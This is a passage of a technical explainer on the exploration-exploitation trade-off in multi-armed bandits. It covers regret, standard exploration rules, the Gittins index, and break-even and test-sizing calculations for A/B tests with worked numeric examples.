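# Exploration versus exploitation over medium-run horizons: when a deployed learning system should pay to learn

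## What exploration costs and what it buys

The exploration–exploitation trade-off arises when a decision-maker can find out how good an option is only by choosing it. Exploitation means choosing the option with the best current estimate. Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn from the result, even though its expected immediate reward is lower. Doctors comparing treatments and shops setting prices face this trade-off. So do many deployed software systems, such as recommendation engines and advertising systems, whose choices produce much of the data they later learn from.

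*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news website as a running example. A reader arrives, the site shows one of several headlines, and the reader either clicks or does not. The site gets no information about whether that reader would have clicked on a different headline. A bandit problem is a repeated choice of this kind, in which only the chosen option's result is observed. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts can learn about a machine only by playing it.

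The problem is hard because the learner doesn't see the results of the options it passes up. Slivkins contrasts the news site with an investor who buys one stock each morning and can look up in the evening how every other stock did. That investor has no reason to buy a stock just to learn about it. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) make the same point about algorithms in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. If every option's result were visible, a rule that always chose the option with the best average so far would do well, even though the decisions were still made one at a time.

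The example so far treats all readers as alike, but a real site usually has some information about each reader before it chooses a headline, such as location or device. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, a bandit problem in which features of each case are visible before the choice. Different headlines may suit different readers, so the site has to learn a policy, which maps readers' features to headlines. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) treats résumé screening as a contextual bandit too. Foster and Rakhlin list documented uses of one family of contextual-bandit methods at the ride-hailing firm Uber, the payments company Adyen and the travel site Expedia.

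### Counting the loss

The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the truly best option. It needs a horizon, which is the number of decisions, or the time, over which results count. With a horizon of $T$ decisions, Slivkins defines regret as

$$R(T) = \mu^{*}\,T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t),$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the true average reward of the best option and $\mu(a_t)$ is the true average reward of the option chosen at decision $t$. If one headline truly draws clicks from 6% of readers and another from 5%, then showing the weaker one to 1,000 readers adds ten clicks of regret, however those particular readers happen to behave. It makes no difference why the site showed it. A deliberate trial of a poor headline and a long, ignorant attachment to it cost the same per reader, which is what makes regret useful here: the price of exploring and the price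 of not exploring are on one scale.

The obvious way to run the site is the greedy rule, which picks the option with the highest average result so far, updates that average with the new result and repeats. Its estimates improve as results arrive, but it never picks an option in order to learn about it.

For example, an operator may know that option A succeeds half the time but not that option B succeeds 60% of the time. B gets a single trial, which fails with probability 0.4. If it fails, B's average is zero against A's 0.5, so the greedy rule picks A and never tries B again. This is called lock-in, which means settling permanently on a worse option because early bad luck ended trials of the better one. Each decision during lock-in loses 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 expected successes. Lock-in happens on the first trial with probability 0.4, so expected regret is at least 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 per later decision.

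| Decisions after the trial | Expected regret, at least | Regret if the trial failed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 5 |
| 500 | 20 | 50 |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The middle column is a lower bound because B can also succeed at first and fail repeatedly later. The greedy rule keeps choosing B while its average is at least one-half, but drops it permanently once failures outnumber successes. Over an unlimited run, the chance of this happening is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, so the long-run loss is about 0.067 per decision rather than 0.04.

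In Foster and Rakhlin's version, one option always gives a reward of exactly one-half and the other succeeds three times in four, so the greedy rule gets stuck with probability one-quarter. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (2018) gives the general bound on the expected loss for two options that both start unknown. The bound is half the product of the chance of a first failure, the gap between the options, and the number of remaining decisions, where the half allows for how the rule breaks ties.

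The right-hand column matters to anyone who will run the system only once. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) points out that greedy regret has a large variance as well as a bad average. In the example, an operator with 50,000 decisions to make loses 2,000 successes on average, but individual outcomes vary widely. In four cases out of ten the operator loses 5,000 on the first bad draw, and in the rest the loss may be zero.

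More trials make that accident less likely, though the first few help only a little. Suppose the operator gives B a fixed number of trials, whatever the results, before the greedy rule takes over. The probability that B's average is below one-half is 32% after five trials, 15% after 25, and about 2% after 101. These trials lose nothing on average only because B is better. If B succeeded 40% of the time instead, each trial would lose an average of 0.1 successes, and 25 trials would lose 2.5. That is more than the loss of 2 shown in the table for 50 decisions, an eighth of the loss of 20 for 500, and a negligible fraction of the loss for 50,000. The operator doesn't know B's true success rate, so this comparison alone can't determine whether to run the trials. But it shows that whether the same set of trials is worthwhile can depend on how many decisions follow.

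### Four standard rules

Most practical systems explore by one of four rules or a variant of one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that helps to distinguish them. Option 1 has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, option 2 has succeeded 400 times in 1,000, and option 3 has succeeded twice in five. The greedy rule picks option 1 and will almost certainly keep picking it. Option 2 has been tried often enough to show that it is worse than option 1, but option 3 might be better than either, and five trials are too few to tell.

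Epsilon-greedy adds random choice to the greedy rule. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ it picks the option with the best average, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks at random from all the options. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one decision in ten is random, so options 2 and 3 each get about 3% of the traffic. Russo and colleagues object that the rule gives option 2, which has practically no chance of being best, as much traffic as option 3. Some versions shrink $\varepsilon$ as results accumulate.

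Explore-then-commit tries each option $N$ times, then uses the one with the highest average for the rest of the horizon. Companies do this when they run an A/B test, showing two page layouts to equal shares of visitors and then adopting the winner. The choice of $N$ depends on the horizon. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) sets it at $(T/K)^{2/3}$, rounded up, for $K$ options and $T$ decisions. With two options, that means trying each 9 times out of 50 decisions, 40 times out of 500, or 855 times out of 50,000. Exploration takes up 36% of the shortest horizon and 3.4% of the longest.

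The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, gives every option a score made of its average plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the highest score. In a common form, UCB1, the score at decision $t$ is

$$\text{average} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the rule has tried that option. In the three-option case, after 2,005 decisions, the scores come to 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so UCB1 picks option 3. If option 3 really succeeds 40% of the time, its score takes roughly another 140 trials to sink below that of option 1, at a cost of about 28 successes. Random luck plays no part in where UCB explores, but the bonus can be a generous one.

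Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, replaces the bonus with a random draw. It keeps a probability distribution over each option's true success rate. If results are yes-or-no and there is no prior knowledge, this is a beta distribution, a curve on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. At each decision, the rule draws a success rate from each option's distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. Each option therefore gets traffic in proportion to the probability that it is the best. In an example from Russo and colleagues, the shares are about 82% for option 1, practically none for option 2 and 18% for option 3.

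### What a long-run guarantee leaves open

Theorists judge such rules first by whether expected regret grows more slowly than time, meaning that expected regret divided by $T$ goes to zero as $T$ goes to infinity. A rule that passes this test cannot stay locked in to a worse option. The greedy rule fails because its regret grows in proportion to $T$. The others can pass with suitable settings. Foster and Rakhlin show that regret grows at worst roughly as $T^{2/3}$ for a well-tuned epsilon-greedy or explore-then-commit rule, and roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ for UCB, which is the best possible worst-case rate. Going from 500 decisions to 50,000 multiplies $T$ by 100, $T^{2/3}$ by about 22 and $\sqrt{T}$ by 10.

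These results describe how fast regret grows and give little information about how large it is. Theorists write them in notation that deliberately omits constant factors, as Slivkins explains, so a rule with a better growth rate may have much higher regret at first. A guarantee that regret per decision will approach zero also doesn't specify how long that will take.

Sharper results have the same limitation. In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) consider a company that tests two website layouts and then keeps the winner for the rest of the month. They prove that, in the limit, even the best rule of this type has twice the regret of the best rule that may switch at any time. If the company does not know the gap $\Delta$ between the options in advance, and rewards are normally distributed with a variance of one, the two regrets over $T$ decisions approach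 $4\ln(T)/\Delta$ and $2\ln(T)/\Delta$. For a gap of 0.1 and 500 decisions, the formulas give 249 and 124. But choosing the worse option every time would give a regret of only 50. Both figures are therefore impossible at that horizon, and the factor of two between them is no guide to which rule to use. At 50,000 decisions, the formulas give 433 and 216, against a maximum regret of 5,000, and begin to be informative. Garivier and colleagues also note that algorithms in numerical experiments can have less regret than a lower bound that holds only in the limit.

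In simulations at fixed horizons, the ranking of the rules changes with the horizon. Zhou and colleagues, who also propose their own calibrated greedy rules, ran the standard rules on 100 randomly generated problems with 5,000 repetitions each. The table shows average regret with five options whose success rates were spread evenly between 1% and 99%.

| Rule | 3,000 decisions | 5,000 decisions | 8,000 decisions |
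|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 132 | 218 | 347 |
| Explore-then-commit | 128 | 176 | 238 |
| Epsilon-greedy, shrinking ε | 90.6 | 143 | 220 |
| UCB1 | 114 | 141 | 168 |
| Thompson sampling | 24.1 | 27.1 | 30.1 |

At 3,000 decisions, epsilon-greedy with a shrinking exploration rate performs clearly better than UCB1. At 5,000 it is slightly behind, and by 8,000 UCB1 is well ahead. Which rule a team should prefer therefore depends on how many decisions its product will make.

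The ranking depends on how close the options' success rates are, as well as on the horizon. With two options and evenly spread success rates, UCB1 beat epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.1 at every horizon in the experiment. When the success rates were clustered closer together, epsilon-greedy won at every horizon, with regret ranging from 15.2 against UCB1's 22.8 at 1,200 decisions to 29.2 against 40.6 at 3,200. UCB1 must still overtake it in the long run, because epsilon-greedy with a fixed $\varepsilon$ never stops exploring and its regret therefore grows in proportion to time.

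These results don't justify giving up exploration. The plain greedy rule came last at every horizon in the table, and Thompson sampling beat all the other rules there by a wide margin. The crossing points in these simulations will not carry over to a live product, because success rates spread from 1% to 99% are far easier to tell apart than, say, the conversion rates of two checkout pages.

### The medium run

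Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who plays a slot machine with several arms while waiting for friends to finish a game elsewhere. Looking for the best arm is generally worthwhile if the gambler has time for far more plays than there are arms. If the friends will return before the gambler could try every arm once, it is better to settle for the best of the first few. In the medium run, the gambler has enough time to use some of what he or she learns, but too little for long-run guarantees to determine how much to explore.

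The length of a medium-run horizon depends on the number of decisions it contains, not on calendar time. A roadside banner that changes every three months allows a dozen decisions in three years, while a website that chooses a banner for each visitor can exceed that number within a minute. Gray, Zhu and Ontañón (2021), in *Regression Oracles and Exploration Strategies for Short-Horizon Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied a case near the low end of this range, a fitness game that picks one of three prompts for each player once a day. Nobody plays such a game for thousands of days, and they found little relevant research because standard analyses cover behavior as the number of decisions approaches infinity. In their simulations, versions of epsilon-greedy that predicted each day's result from recent ones did better than UCB.

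The theory gives an organisation good rules for exploring and a warning against always choosing the option that currently looks best, but it doesn't determine how much to explore. The right amount depends on how many decisions remain, how much the existing records already reveal about the options, and how quickly drift, the change over time in how good the options are, makes what the organisation has learned obsolete. The organisation still has to work out which of these facts decide whether the benefits of exploration will come in time, and how to establish them before it commits.

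## Set the horizon and find the break-even point

Organisations plan in weeks and months, so the first step is to turn the planning period into a count of decisions. A shop with 50 customers a day that will replace its checkout system in 60 days has 3,000 decisions left to make with the current one. Feit and Berman (2019), in *Test & Roll*, define the count for several kinds of marketing: for direct mail, it is the size of the mailing list; for paid advertising, the number of people a fixed budget can reach; and for a website, the expected traffic over some period after the test.

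The count should include only customers who arrive while the lesson is still useful. If the new checkout system will make the choice between two old page layouts irrelevant after day 60, the count should exclude customers who arrive later, even if the company expects to be in business for decades. Drift can end the useful period even earlier. The end date is often outside the team's control. *Committing Bandits* (Bui, Johari and Mannor, 2011) gives the example of a product whose release date is set well in advance, so engineers can try alternatives only until then and must keep one of them afterwards.

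Delay matters too. If customers take up to 14 days to decide whether to buy, another 700 people will pass through the shop between the last customer in a test and the last result. They are part of the 3,000, but the result comes too late to affect what they see.

### Discounting and uncertain end dates

Much of the theory replaces the fixed count with a discount factor $g$, a number slightly below one. The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts $g$ times as much, the one after that $g^2$, and so on. The weights add up to $1/(1-g)$, so a factor of 0.999 gives about the same total weight as 1,000 undiscounted decisions. *Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (2016), a study of bandit rules based on information gain, treats this total as an effective horizon.

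Ordinary financial discounting hardly matters in the medium run. At 10% a year, the effective horizon is about ten and a half years of traffic, far beyond the life of most checkout pages. The discount factor is more useful for modelling an unknown end date. If the system has the same small chance, $1-g$, of being withdrawn after each decision, the expected number of decisions is again $1/(1-g)$. For a shop with 350 customers a week and a 2% weekly chance of closure, that is about 17,500 decisions. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that an exponential distribution for an unknown horizon leads to the discounted problem. Which rule is best depends on whether the end date is unknown or already scheduled.

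### The Gittins index

In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins found an exact solution to the discounted problem. Each option gets a number, now called its Gittins index, and the best policy is always to choose the option with the highest index. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The certain option gives a known reward at every decision. The index is the size of that reward at which the decision-maker would be indifferent between taking the certain option from now on and trying the uncertain one with the freedom to switch later.

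In symbols, the index of an option about which the decision-maker's current information is $x$ is

$$\nu(x)=\max_{\tau\geq 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}g^{t}r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}g^{t}\right]},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward from the option's trial number $t$, counting from zero, and $\tau$ is a stopping time, meaning a rule for when to give up that uses only the results so far. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes this ratio as the largest discounted average reward that a good choice of stopping time can achieve.

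Suppose a new option has a 30% chance of always working and a 70% chance of never working. One trial shows which, so the sensible plan is to try it once and keep it only if it works. The formula then gives an index of $0.3/(1-0.7g)$. The index is 0.46 when $g=0.5$, an effective horizon of two decisions, and 0.81 when $g=0.9$, a horizon of ten. With the longer horizon, the option is worth trying even against an alternative known to succeed 80% of the time. The greedy rule would value the option at 0.3 in both cases.

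Looking only one step ahead can give a different answer. Scully and Terenin show this with a search problem in which a person pays to open boxes and keeps one prize. One open box already offers 10. Two closed boxes cost 1 each to open. Box A holds 14 with probability one-half, box B holds 18 with probability one-fifth, and otherwise each is empty. If the searcher could open only one more box, A would be the better choice. But the searcher can open the second box if the first is empty, so starting with B has an expected net value of 11.4, against 11.3 for starting with A. The indices are 12 for A and 13 for B, so the searcher can find the right order by comparing them instead of working through every sequence.

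Surprisingly, a separate number for each option is enough, but only under restrictive conditions. The options must be independent, so that a result from one gives no information about another. Two headlines that share most of their wording would break this condition. An option must also stay unchanged while the decision-maker tries something else. Under constant discounting, waiting shrinks the value of all future rewards by the same factor, so the comparison between idle options never changes. It is therefore best to take the stretch with the highest discounted average first.

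A fixed end date violates the last condition because each time the system chooses one option, it has less time left to benefit from learning about an untried one. Jacko (2019) explains in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* that once the time remaining is part of each option's state, all the states change at every decision, and the optimality proof no longer applies.

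Lattimore gives a counterexample with only two decisions. Option 1 has an expected reward of 0 with a variance of 1, option 2 has a slightly higher expected reward with a variance of one-half, and each result carries noise with a variance of 1. An index adapted to the time remaining selects option 2 once its expected reward exceeds 0.082, but the best policy selects it only above 0.116. When option 2's expected reward is 0.1, the index rule loses about 5% of the expected reward available. The more uncertain option has to come first because no later decision can use information from the final one.

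The failure is usually mild. Lattimore found the index rule almost indistinguishable from the optimal policy in simulations with two options and short horizons, and Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, compared the two at horizons of up to 70 decisions to support using the index as an approximation. The adapted index's bonus for uncertainty also shrinks to nothing as the end approaches, as it should in any medium-run rule. For two options with yes-or-no results, approximation may not be necessary. Jacko computed the exact optimal policy for up to 4,440 decisions on an ordinary computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, although the longest calculations took days.

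However, if one option's success rate is already known, an index that accounts for the time remaining is optimal even with a fixed end date. Lattimore traces this result to work by Bradt and colleagues in 1956. The best policy is to keep trying the unfamiliar option while its index is above the known rate, then switch to the known option for good. Many incumbents are close to this case because they have served so many customers that there is little doubt about their success rate.

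### The break-even condition

An operator can get a useful answer for this case by asking whether a test of fixed size would gain more than it loses, which doesn't require computing an index. Suppose the incumbent version of a checkout page converts 5.0% of customers into buyers. A challenger is expected to convert 4.5%, but the team's uncertainty about that figure has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 percentage point. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the challenger has a 31% chance of being the better page.

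The team shows the challenger to $n$ of its $N$ remaining customers and then uses whichever page has the higher estimated rate for the other $N-n$. Each customer in the test costs an expected 0.005 sales, the difference between the two rates. In return, the team gets the chance to switch if the results are good. If they are poor, it goes back to the incumbent and loses nothing more. The test breaks even when

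$$n\,(c-\mu)\;\leq\;(N-n)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(M_n-c,\,0)\big],$$

where $c$ is the incumbent's rate, $\mu$ is the challenger's expected rate before the test and $M_n$ is its estimated rate afterwards, the posterior mean.

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the old expectation and the test result. The weight on the test is $n/(n+s^2/\sigma^2)$, where $s^2$ is the variance of a single customer's outcome. Here $s^2=0.045\times0.955=0.043$ and $s^2/\sigma^2$ is about 430, so the team's prior opinion counts as much as data from 430 customers. Before the test, nobody knows where the posterior mean will end up, but the model gives it a normal distribution centred on 4.5% with standard deviation

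$$v=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+s^2/\sigma^2}}.$$

A tiny test can hardly move the estimate, so $v$ is close to zero. A huge one reveals the true rate, and $v$ approaches $\sigma$. The expected gain for each later customer is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(M_n-c,0)\big]=v\,\phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{v}\right)-(c-\mu)\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{c-\mu}{v}\right),$$

with $\phi$ the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of a given point. Feit and Berman derive a more general expression for two uncertain options, which reduces to this one when the incumbent's rate is known.

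| Customers in the test | Chance that the team switches | Expected extra sales per 100,000 later customers | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 8 | 3,006 |
| 100 | 12% | 27 | 1,956 |
| 145 | 16% | 42 | 1,863 |
| 200 | 19% | 58 | 1,926 |
| 300 | 22% | 80 | 2,179 |
| 1,000 | 27% | 142 | 4,532 |

A test of this kind is worthwhile only if at least about 1,900 decisions remain, and near that point the best size is about 150 customers. A smaller test loses less but needs a longer horizon to be worthwhile, because it rarely changes the team's choice. If the team describes its uncertainty with a beta distribution of the same mean and spread, two purchases from two customers would not raise the estimate above 5.0%, so a test of one or two people would bring a loss with no benefit.

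The threshold is less precise than it appears in the table. Feit and Berman consider the normal approximation reliable for base rates between 5% and 95%, and 4.5% is just outside that range. Under the beta version, which gives slightly more probability to high conversion rates, the 145-customer test breaks even at about 1,525 decisions instead of 1,863. A team that can stop early after a run of poor results will do at least as well as one that must finish the test, so its threshold may be even lower.

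The spread of the prior matters far more. With the expected shortfall held at half a point, reducing $\sigma$ from one point to half a point raises the shortest worthwhile horizon from about 1,900 decisions to about 70,000. Raising $\sigma$ to two points lowers it to below 100. A team therefore needs to estimate how wrong its expectation about the challenger could be, as well as whether the challenger is likely to be worse.

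The speed at which results can settle the question matters just as much. *Nearly optimal exploration-exploitation decision thresholds* (Dimitrakakis, 2006) gives a simpler condition for a fixed number of decisions: exploring is worthwhile if $N\delta p > q-(q+\delta)p$, where $N$ is the number of later decisions, $q$ is the estimated reward of the current favourite and $p$ is the probability that the challenger beats it by at least $\delta$. For the checkout page, with $\delta$ at half a percentage point, about 52 later decisions are enough to meet this condition. It assumes that a single trial will reveal whether the challenger is better by that margin, which Dimitrakakis acknowledges is optimistic. This may be nearly true for a machine that either runs or doesn't, but when 95% of customers don't buy anyway, one customer's failure to buy reveals almost nothing.

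Under discounting, the same test with 145 customers breaks even at an effective horizon of about 1,790 decisions, close to the figure for a fixed end date. A first estimate will therefore be about the same whether the team assumes a scheduled end date or a constant chance of closure.

### Applying it to the calendar

If $D$ customers pass through while the team waits for results, only $N-n-D$ later customers can benefit, so the break-even horizon rises by exactly $D$. For the shop with 50 customers a day and a 14-day wait, the 145-customer test needs 1,863 + 700 = 2,563 decisions to break even, or about 51 days. With 45 days left, the shop has 2,250 decisions to make. A team that ignored the delay would approve the test, even though the test would lose 0.73 expected sales and recover only 0.59. Many teams also split traffic evenly during the test to protect the comparison from week-to-week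 changes. This adds another 145 to the break-even horizon because 145 customers see the incumbent during the test.

Counting customers who arrive after the page is replaced is a worse mistake. Suppose the team plans for a full year, or 18,250 decisions, when the page will be replaced in 60 days. Based on the full year, the team would test about 1,000 customers and expect to gain 18 sales. But only 1,300 customers will be left to benefit once the results are in, so the test will lose an expected 5 sales and recover only 1.8.

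Even when calculated correctly, the gain from a test can be too small to justify the trouble of running it. With 60 days left, the best test uses about 200 customers and gains an average of 0.2 sales on top of the 150 that the incumbent would produce, which is worth less than an hour of an engineer's time. Any fixed cost of setting up the test therefore belongs on the left of the break-even condition. The gain grows quickly with the horizon. Without the delay, it is about 8 sales at 10,000 decisions, from a test of roughly 720 customers, and about 155 sales at 100,000 decisions, from a test of roughly 3,000.

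### Two equally promising options

Often there is no incumbent, or no reason to expect the new option to be worse. Then a test has no expected cost while it runs, because neither group gets the option with the lower expected result. The price is the opportunity to give the eventual winner to everyone. Feit and Berman call this form of explore-then-commit "test and roll". If both options have the same prior and normally distributed results, the most profitable number of customers on whom to try each option is

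$$n^{*}=\frac{\sqrt{4Nk+9k^{2}}-3k}{4},\qquad\text{where } k=s^{2}/\sigma^{2}.$$

With a base rate of 5% and $\sigma$ again at 1 point, this gives 247 customers per option when $N$ is 2,000, 790 when it is 10,000 and 3,108 when it is 100,000. The test uses 25% of the customers when $N$ is 2,000 and 6% when it is 100,000.

For large $N$, the formula approaches $(s/2\sigma)\sqrt{N}$. The square root comes from balancing two losses. The loss from running the test rises in proportion to $n$. The expected loss from rolling out the wrong option is proportional to $N$ but falls roughly as $1/n$, because a larger test leads to fewer mistakes, and those that remain tend to involve nearly equal options. Their sum is smallest when $n$ grows as $\sqrt{N}$. At short horizons the formula's other terms matter, and the best test size approaches one-sixth of the customers for each option.

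Jacko reports a similar result by Cheng and colleagues for yes-or-no outcomes. If every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible for both options, the best test size approaches $\sqrt{2N}$ people in total, or about 141 out of 10,000. That is far fewer than the 1,580 above, because with such a wide prior the two options will probably differ by a lot.

*Committing Bandits* reaches a different result, with the best test length growing only as the logarithm of the horizon, because it makes a different assumption about what the team knows beforehand. Bui and colleagues hold the gap between the options fixed as the horizon grows, so the chance of picking the wrong one falls exponentially as the test gets longer. Feit and Berman average over many possible gaps, including some too small for any practical test to detect. The logarithmic result is also of little practical help at these horizons.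 With 100,000 customers and a known gap of 1 point, Bui and colleagues' algorithm requires a test of about 115,000 customers per option, which is more than the company has.

### Why a significance test gives the wrong size

Most companies size their tests with a different formula, taken from scientific research. It sets the sample size so that a difference of a chosen size will probably reach statistical significance, usually with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. For a 1-percentage-point difference from a 5% base rate, it requires about 7,456 customers per option. The formula doesn't include the number of customers the decision will affect, so it gives the same answer for a shop with 2,000 customers as for one with ten million.

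Feit and Berman argue that the formula guards against the wrong error, a false alarm in which the tester concludes that two equally good options differ. In science that error puts a false claim into the literature, but a shop that picks either of two equal pages loses nothing if switching is free. The conventional test also gives no guidance when the result isn't significant, which is likely when traffic is limited.

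In the checkout example, 10 sales among the 145 customers in the test are enough to raise the challenger's estimated rate above 5.0%, but it would need 13 to differ significantly from 5.0% in the usual two-sided test. With the beta prior, requiring significance reduces the chance of switching from 15% to 3% and halves the expected gain per later customer, so the break-even horizon doubles from about 1,525 decisions to about 3,050.

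Feit and Berman applied their method to three kinds of marketing. To estimate how much options typically differ, they used results from 2,101 website tests, five display-advertising experiments by one advertiser and 30 catalogue mailings by a retailer. The table compares their test sizes and expected results with those of a conventional test. It also includes Thompson sampling, which keeps adjusting each option's share of traffic as results arrive.

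| | Website | Display advertising | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Test and roll, group sizes | 2,284 each | 11,391 each | 588 and 1,884 |
| Significance test, group sizes | 18,468 each | 4,782,433 each | 7,822 and 15,999 |
| Chance that test and roll picks the worse option | 10.0% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| Expected result, test and roll | 69,536 clicks | 12.73 million dollars | 3.48 million dollars |
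| Expected result, significance test | 69,060 clicks | not feasible | 3.29 million dollars |
| Expected result, Thompson sampling | 69,672 clicks | 12.80 million dollars | 3.50 million dollars |

In the advertising case, the conventional test would need more than nine times as many people as the campaign could reach, but a test on just over 2% of the audience still picks the better option 93% of the time. In the catalogue case, the groups are unequal because the retailer expects customers who receive a catalogue to spend more. Withholding it is therefore expensive, so the retailer withholds it from only 588 people.

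These results are calculations from estimated priors, and no company ran the recommended tests to check them. The advertising figures also depend on Feit and Berman's assumption that advertising would on average just cover its cost, because the original experiments did not report the effect of the ads. The benefit also varies. On the website, the smaller test gains 476 clicks out of about 69,000, or 0.7%, and a team might reasonably give that up for a more certain answer. A team that is unsure of its prior should lean towards a larger test, since Feit and Berman found that a test that is too small loses more than one that is too large by the same amount.

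The argument against significance tests holds only if a wrong choice loses nothing more than ordinary reward. Feit and Berman exclude decisions where the decision-maker is risk-averse or where deploying the worse option would do serious harm, as in clinical trials. If replacing the incumbent involves switching costs, such as retraining staff or rewriting software, a false alarm wastes that money, so the challenger should have to beat the incumbent by enough to recover it over the remaining customers.

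## Judge how much the existing data already settle

Exploration has value only if some plausible result would change a later decision. In the checkout example, the result would have to lift the challenger's estimate from 4.5% to above the incumbent's 5.0%. How likely that is depends on how much the team already knows about the challenger.

When the team's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the break-even horizon is about 1,900 decisions. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points and everything else stays the same, the chance that the challenger is better falls from 31% to 4.8%, and the break-even horizon rises to about 2.57 million decisions, or 140 years at 50 customers a day.

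The effect is so large because a narrower prior makes a useful test both bigger and less rewarding. The team's prior opinion now counts as much as results from about 4,775 customers, up from 430. In a test of 145 customers, about six or seven should buy. Ten sales are enough to change the team's choice under the wider prior, but the narrower one requires 32. That many sales will practically never occur, so the test would lose 0.7 expected sales with almost no chance of changing the choice. The test that breaks even soonest now needs about 10,500 customers, 72 times as many. Even then, the expected gain is only 2 sales per 100,000 later customers instead of 42, because a challenger that proves better will probably be better by very little. The team therefore needs nearly 1,500 times as many later customers to make up for the sales lost in the test.

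A team can become this confident by observing the challenger. In the table's example, the team starts from the 1-point prior, and past customers who saw the challenger bought at exactly the expected rate of 4.5%.

| Past customers who saw the challenger | Remaining standard deviation | Chance that the challenger is better | Break-even horizon | Test size at that horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 point | 31% | 1,900 | 145 |
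| 450 | 0.7 points | 24% | 10,700 | 525 |
| 1,300 | 0.5 points | 16% | 70,000 | 1,750 |
| 4,350 | 0.3 points | 4.8% | 2.57 million | 10,500 |

Records can also settle the question in the challenger's favour. If those 4,350 customers had bought at a rate of 5.2%, the estimate would be 5.1%, and the team could adopt the challenger without a test.

Overconfidence in the existing data can lose more sales than excessive doubt. With 100,000 decisions left, a team that assumes a spread of 0.3 points when 1 point is right will skip a test that would gain an expected 155 sales. A team that makes the opposite mistake will test the challenger on about 3,000 customers and lose about 37 sales: 15 during the test and 22 from sometimes adopting a challenger that did well only by luck. A team unsure which figure is right should lean towards the wider one.

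If nobody has tried the challenger, the results of earlier tests can show how wide the prior should be. Feit and Berman fit a hierarchical model, which separates real differences between options from the chance variation in each test. For the retailer's catalogues, the model implied that 23.2% of campaigns would reduce profit after mailing costs of about 80 cents per customer, so a test could quite plausibly favour not mailing and change the decision. They also show that, for two equally promising options, the relative loss from having to test, compared with already knowing which is better, is largest when the prior spread is moderate. When the spread is tiny, the choice matters little, and when it is large, a short test finds the better option.

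### Volume and coverage

Only records that bear on the challenger can narrow its prior. With data from a million customers who saw the incumbent page, a team can estimate that page's conversion rate to within about 0.02 percentage points, but it learns nothing about the challenger unless the two pages share features that a model can use. Li and colleagues note a similar gap in hiring records, because a firm learns the outcome only for applicants it interviewed.

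The simplest check is to count the records for each option within each group of cases. Suppose 6,000 desktop users and 40 phone users have seen the challenger. If the team holds a separate prior for each group, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the desktop results reduce that standard deviation to 0.26 points but the phone results reduce it only to 0.96, so the total of 6,040 is a poor guide to how much is known about phone users. The ratio $s^2/\sigma^2$ is again a useful yardstick. It gives the number of records of an option within a group needed to remove half of the prior variance, which is 430 in this example.

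Counting breaks down when there are many features, because most combinations occur rarely or never. A linear model, which predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of features, can carry information from one combination to another. If the vector $z_i$ holds the features of past record $i$, including the option chosen, the matrix

$$V=\lambda I+\sum_i z_i z_i^{\top}$$

summarises what the records cover. Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that makes $V$ invertible. For a new case with features $x$, the uncertainty term is $x^{\top}V^{-1}x$. Multiplying it by the noise variance of a single outcome gives roughly the variance of the model's prediction. Its reciprocal is therefore roughly the number of direct observations of that case that would give the same precision. If the only features are indicators for the options, the term is $1/(\lambda+n)$, where $n$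 is the number of records for the option.

Pricing shows how different coverage and volume can be. Suppose demand is a straight-line function of price, and $n$ past prices have mean $\bar p$ and standard deviation $w$. Ignoring $\lambda$, the uncertainty term at price $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac{(p-\bar p)^2}{w^2}\right).$$

A seller whose past prices averaged \$20 is considering \$25. If the seller has 10,000 records and their prices have a standard deviation of 10 cents, the term is 0.25, so the records are worth about 4 direct observations at \$25. With only 400 records but a standard deviation of \$2, the term is 0.018, and the records are worth about 55 such observations.

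A team should calculate the term for the cases and options it expects to face, because a typical past record will nearly always look well covered. A low value is reassuring only if the model is right. The term assumes that demand follows the same straight line up to \$25, and it can't show whether customers have changed since the seller collected the records.

### Starting with records from the same setting

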